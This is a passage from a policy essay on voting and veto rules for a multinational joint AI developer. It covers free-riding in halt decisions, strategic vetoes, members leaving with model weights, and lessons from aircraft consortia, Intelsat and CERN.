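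If any one of the five states can halt the run, a state's vote matters only when the other four have not raised an alarm. A state that gets a warning in that situation should put the chance of a real danger at less than half a per cent, so it may stay silent. If all five reason this way, each may rely on the others to act and nobody will. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that such reasoning can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person when its verdict must be unanimous.

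Governments may also vote to halt for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose each state would stop a safe run in 5 per cent of reviews to win a larger work share or a senior post. Under the one-state rule, the chance of halting a safe run then rises from 41 to 54 per cent. Other members may start to dismiss real warnings as bargaining. Requiring a state to show its evidence to independent experts would make it harder to halt a run as a bargaining tactic. Limiting how often a state could halt a run alone would discourage the tactic, because each use would leave the state with fewer halts. But a state that had reached its limit could then be unable to halt a dangerous run alone.

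### Can a veto work as a safety brake?

A government may want a veto to delay AI development, although critics usually treat such delay as a drawback in aircraft projects. Members can resume a halted training run a month later, but they may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model or the loss of control over one. There is a good case for letting a minority stop the work when mistakes are irreversible and members have different information.

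A veto could also keep one government from using the project to dominate the others. Forethought gives this as one of the main reasons for having an international project. Its plan would spread the data centres across the nine founding members, with half in the United States, and give all their leaders access to kill switches. These are meant to deter the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. If each leader could use the switches alone, eight allies with 15 per cent of the equity would have a strong de facto veto over the United States. They might also use it to extract concessions, so the United States would have reason to demand that several leaders act together.

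A veto in a joint project can stop only that project. If five states halt their training run while companies elsewhere continue, they may delay their own model by six months without delaying the danger at all. Forethought and the two MAGIC papers therefore propose a project with a monopoly, or at least a large lead. The bridge-power developer would have neither, so its members' vetoes could keep it from causing harm itself but would do little to prevent harm from its competitors.

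### Why members might build or buy elsewhere

The same vetoes may drive members away by causing delays. Suppose the joint developer's model can handle tasks four times as long as any other model a member could get. That is a lead of two doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a delay of 7.2 months would eliminate it. A member that expected longer delays would have little reason to keep paying, unless it mainly wanted independence from foreign suppliers.

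The bridge powers would probably start without any lead. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and no coalition of middle powers can match that. Members could already buy access to better models than their own project would likely produce at first. Scharpf's exit test therefore predicts that members would lose interest in a slow joint developer before it could trap them. Governments that fear an American or Chinese supplier might cut them off have more reason to stay, because a purchased model does not give them the security they want.

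A state could also defeat a safety veto by leaving. If one state halted a training run, another might leave with the weights, the code and some of the researchers, and continue the work alone. It would then be free of the partners most worried about safety. To prevent this, a treaty would have to control copies and computing power as well as votes. Forethought would forbid members to train models above a certain amount of computation without the project's approval, and would cut off AI-related trade with countries that defied the ban. Such penalties would discourage members from leaving. They would also make the project more of a trap, since a member that disliked its decisions would have no lawful way to develop advanced AI on its own.

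Forethought suggests starting with a temporary treaty and negotiating permanent terms no later than five years after the developer achieves AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members also began with a temporary agreement, which favoured the United States, and replaced it in 1973 with one that capped the American vote at 40 per cent. But the United States had reason to expect its technological lead to shrink. If one state's lead in AI kept growing, it would have little reason to give up votes later, so its partners should ask for protections at the start.

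### Where aircraft and physics laboratories mislead

Aircraft projects are a useful guide to disputes over leadership, sites and know-how. A joint AI developer would have to decide which company leads and what its partners may learn, and disputes over these questions helped to end the Franco-German fighter. But governments split aircraft work by giving each country parts to manufacture, whereas one group can train a model for every member to use. This could make some side payments less wasteful, since running the same model for another country costs far less than building a second production line. Theft and exit are also easier than in an aircraft project, because a partner can copy the trained model and leave with it.

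CERN is a good model for research that can wait. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's success partly to a single shared site, a scientific and a political delegate from each country, and stable funding that a treaty guarantees for decades. Stable funding suits an accelerator because its discoveries are still worth making if they come two years late, but an AI developer with a fixed budget could fall behind its competitors within a year.

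CERN also publishes its results, its members do not need to agree on who may use a newly discovered particle, and no company offers to sell them the same discoveries sooner. Governments that adopted CERN's voting rules for an AI developer would still need rules for secrecy, release and emergency halts. CERN's two-thirds majority for starting a programme might work well for approving a training run. But if halting the run also took two-thirds, four of the five states would have to recognise the danger, and with the odds in the example, they would stop the run only 53 per cent of the time.
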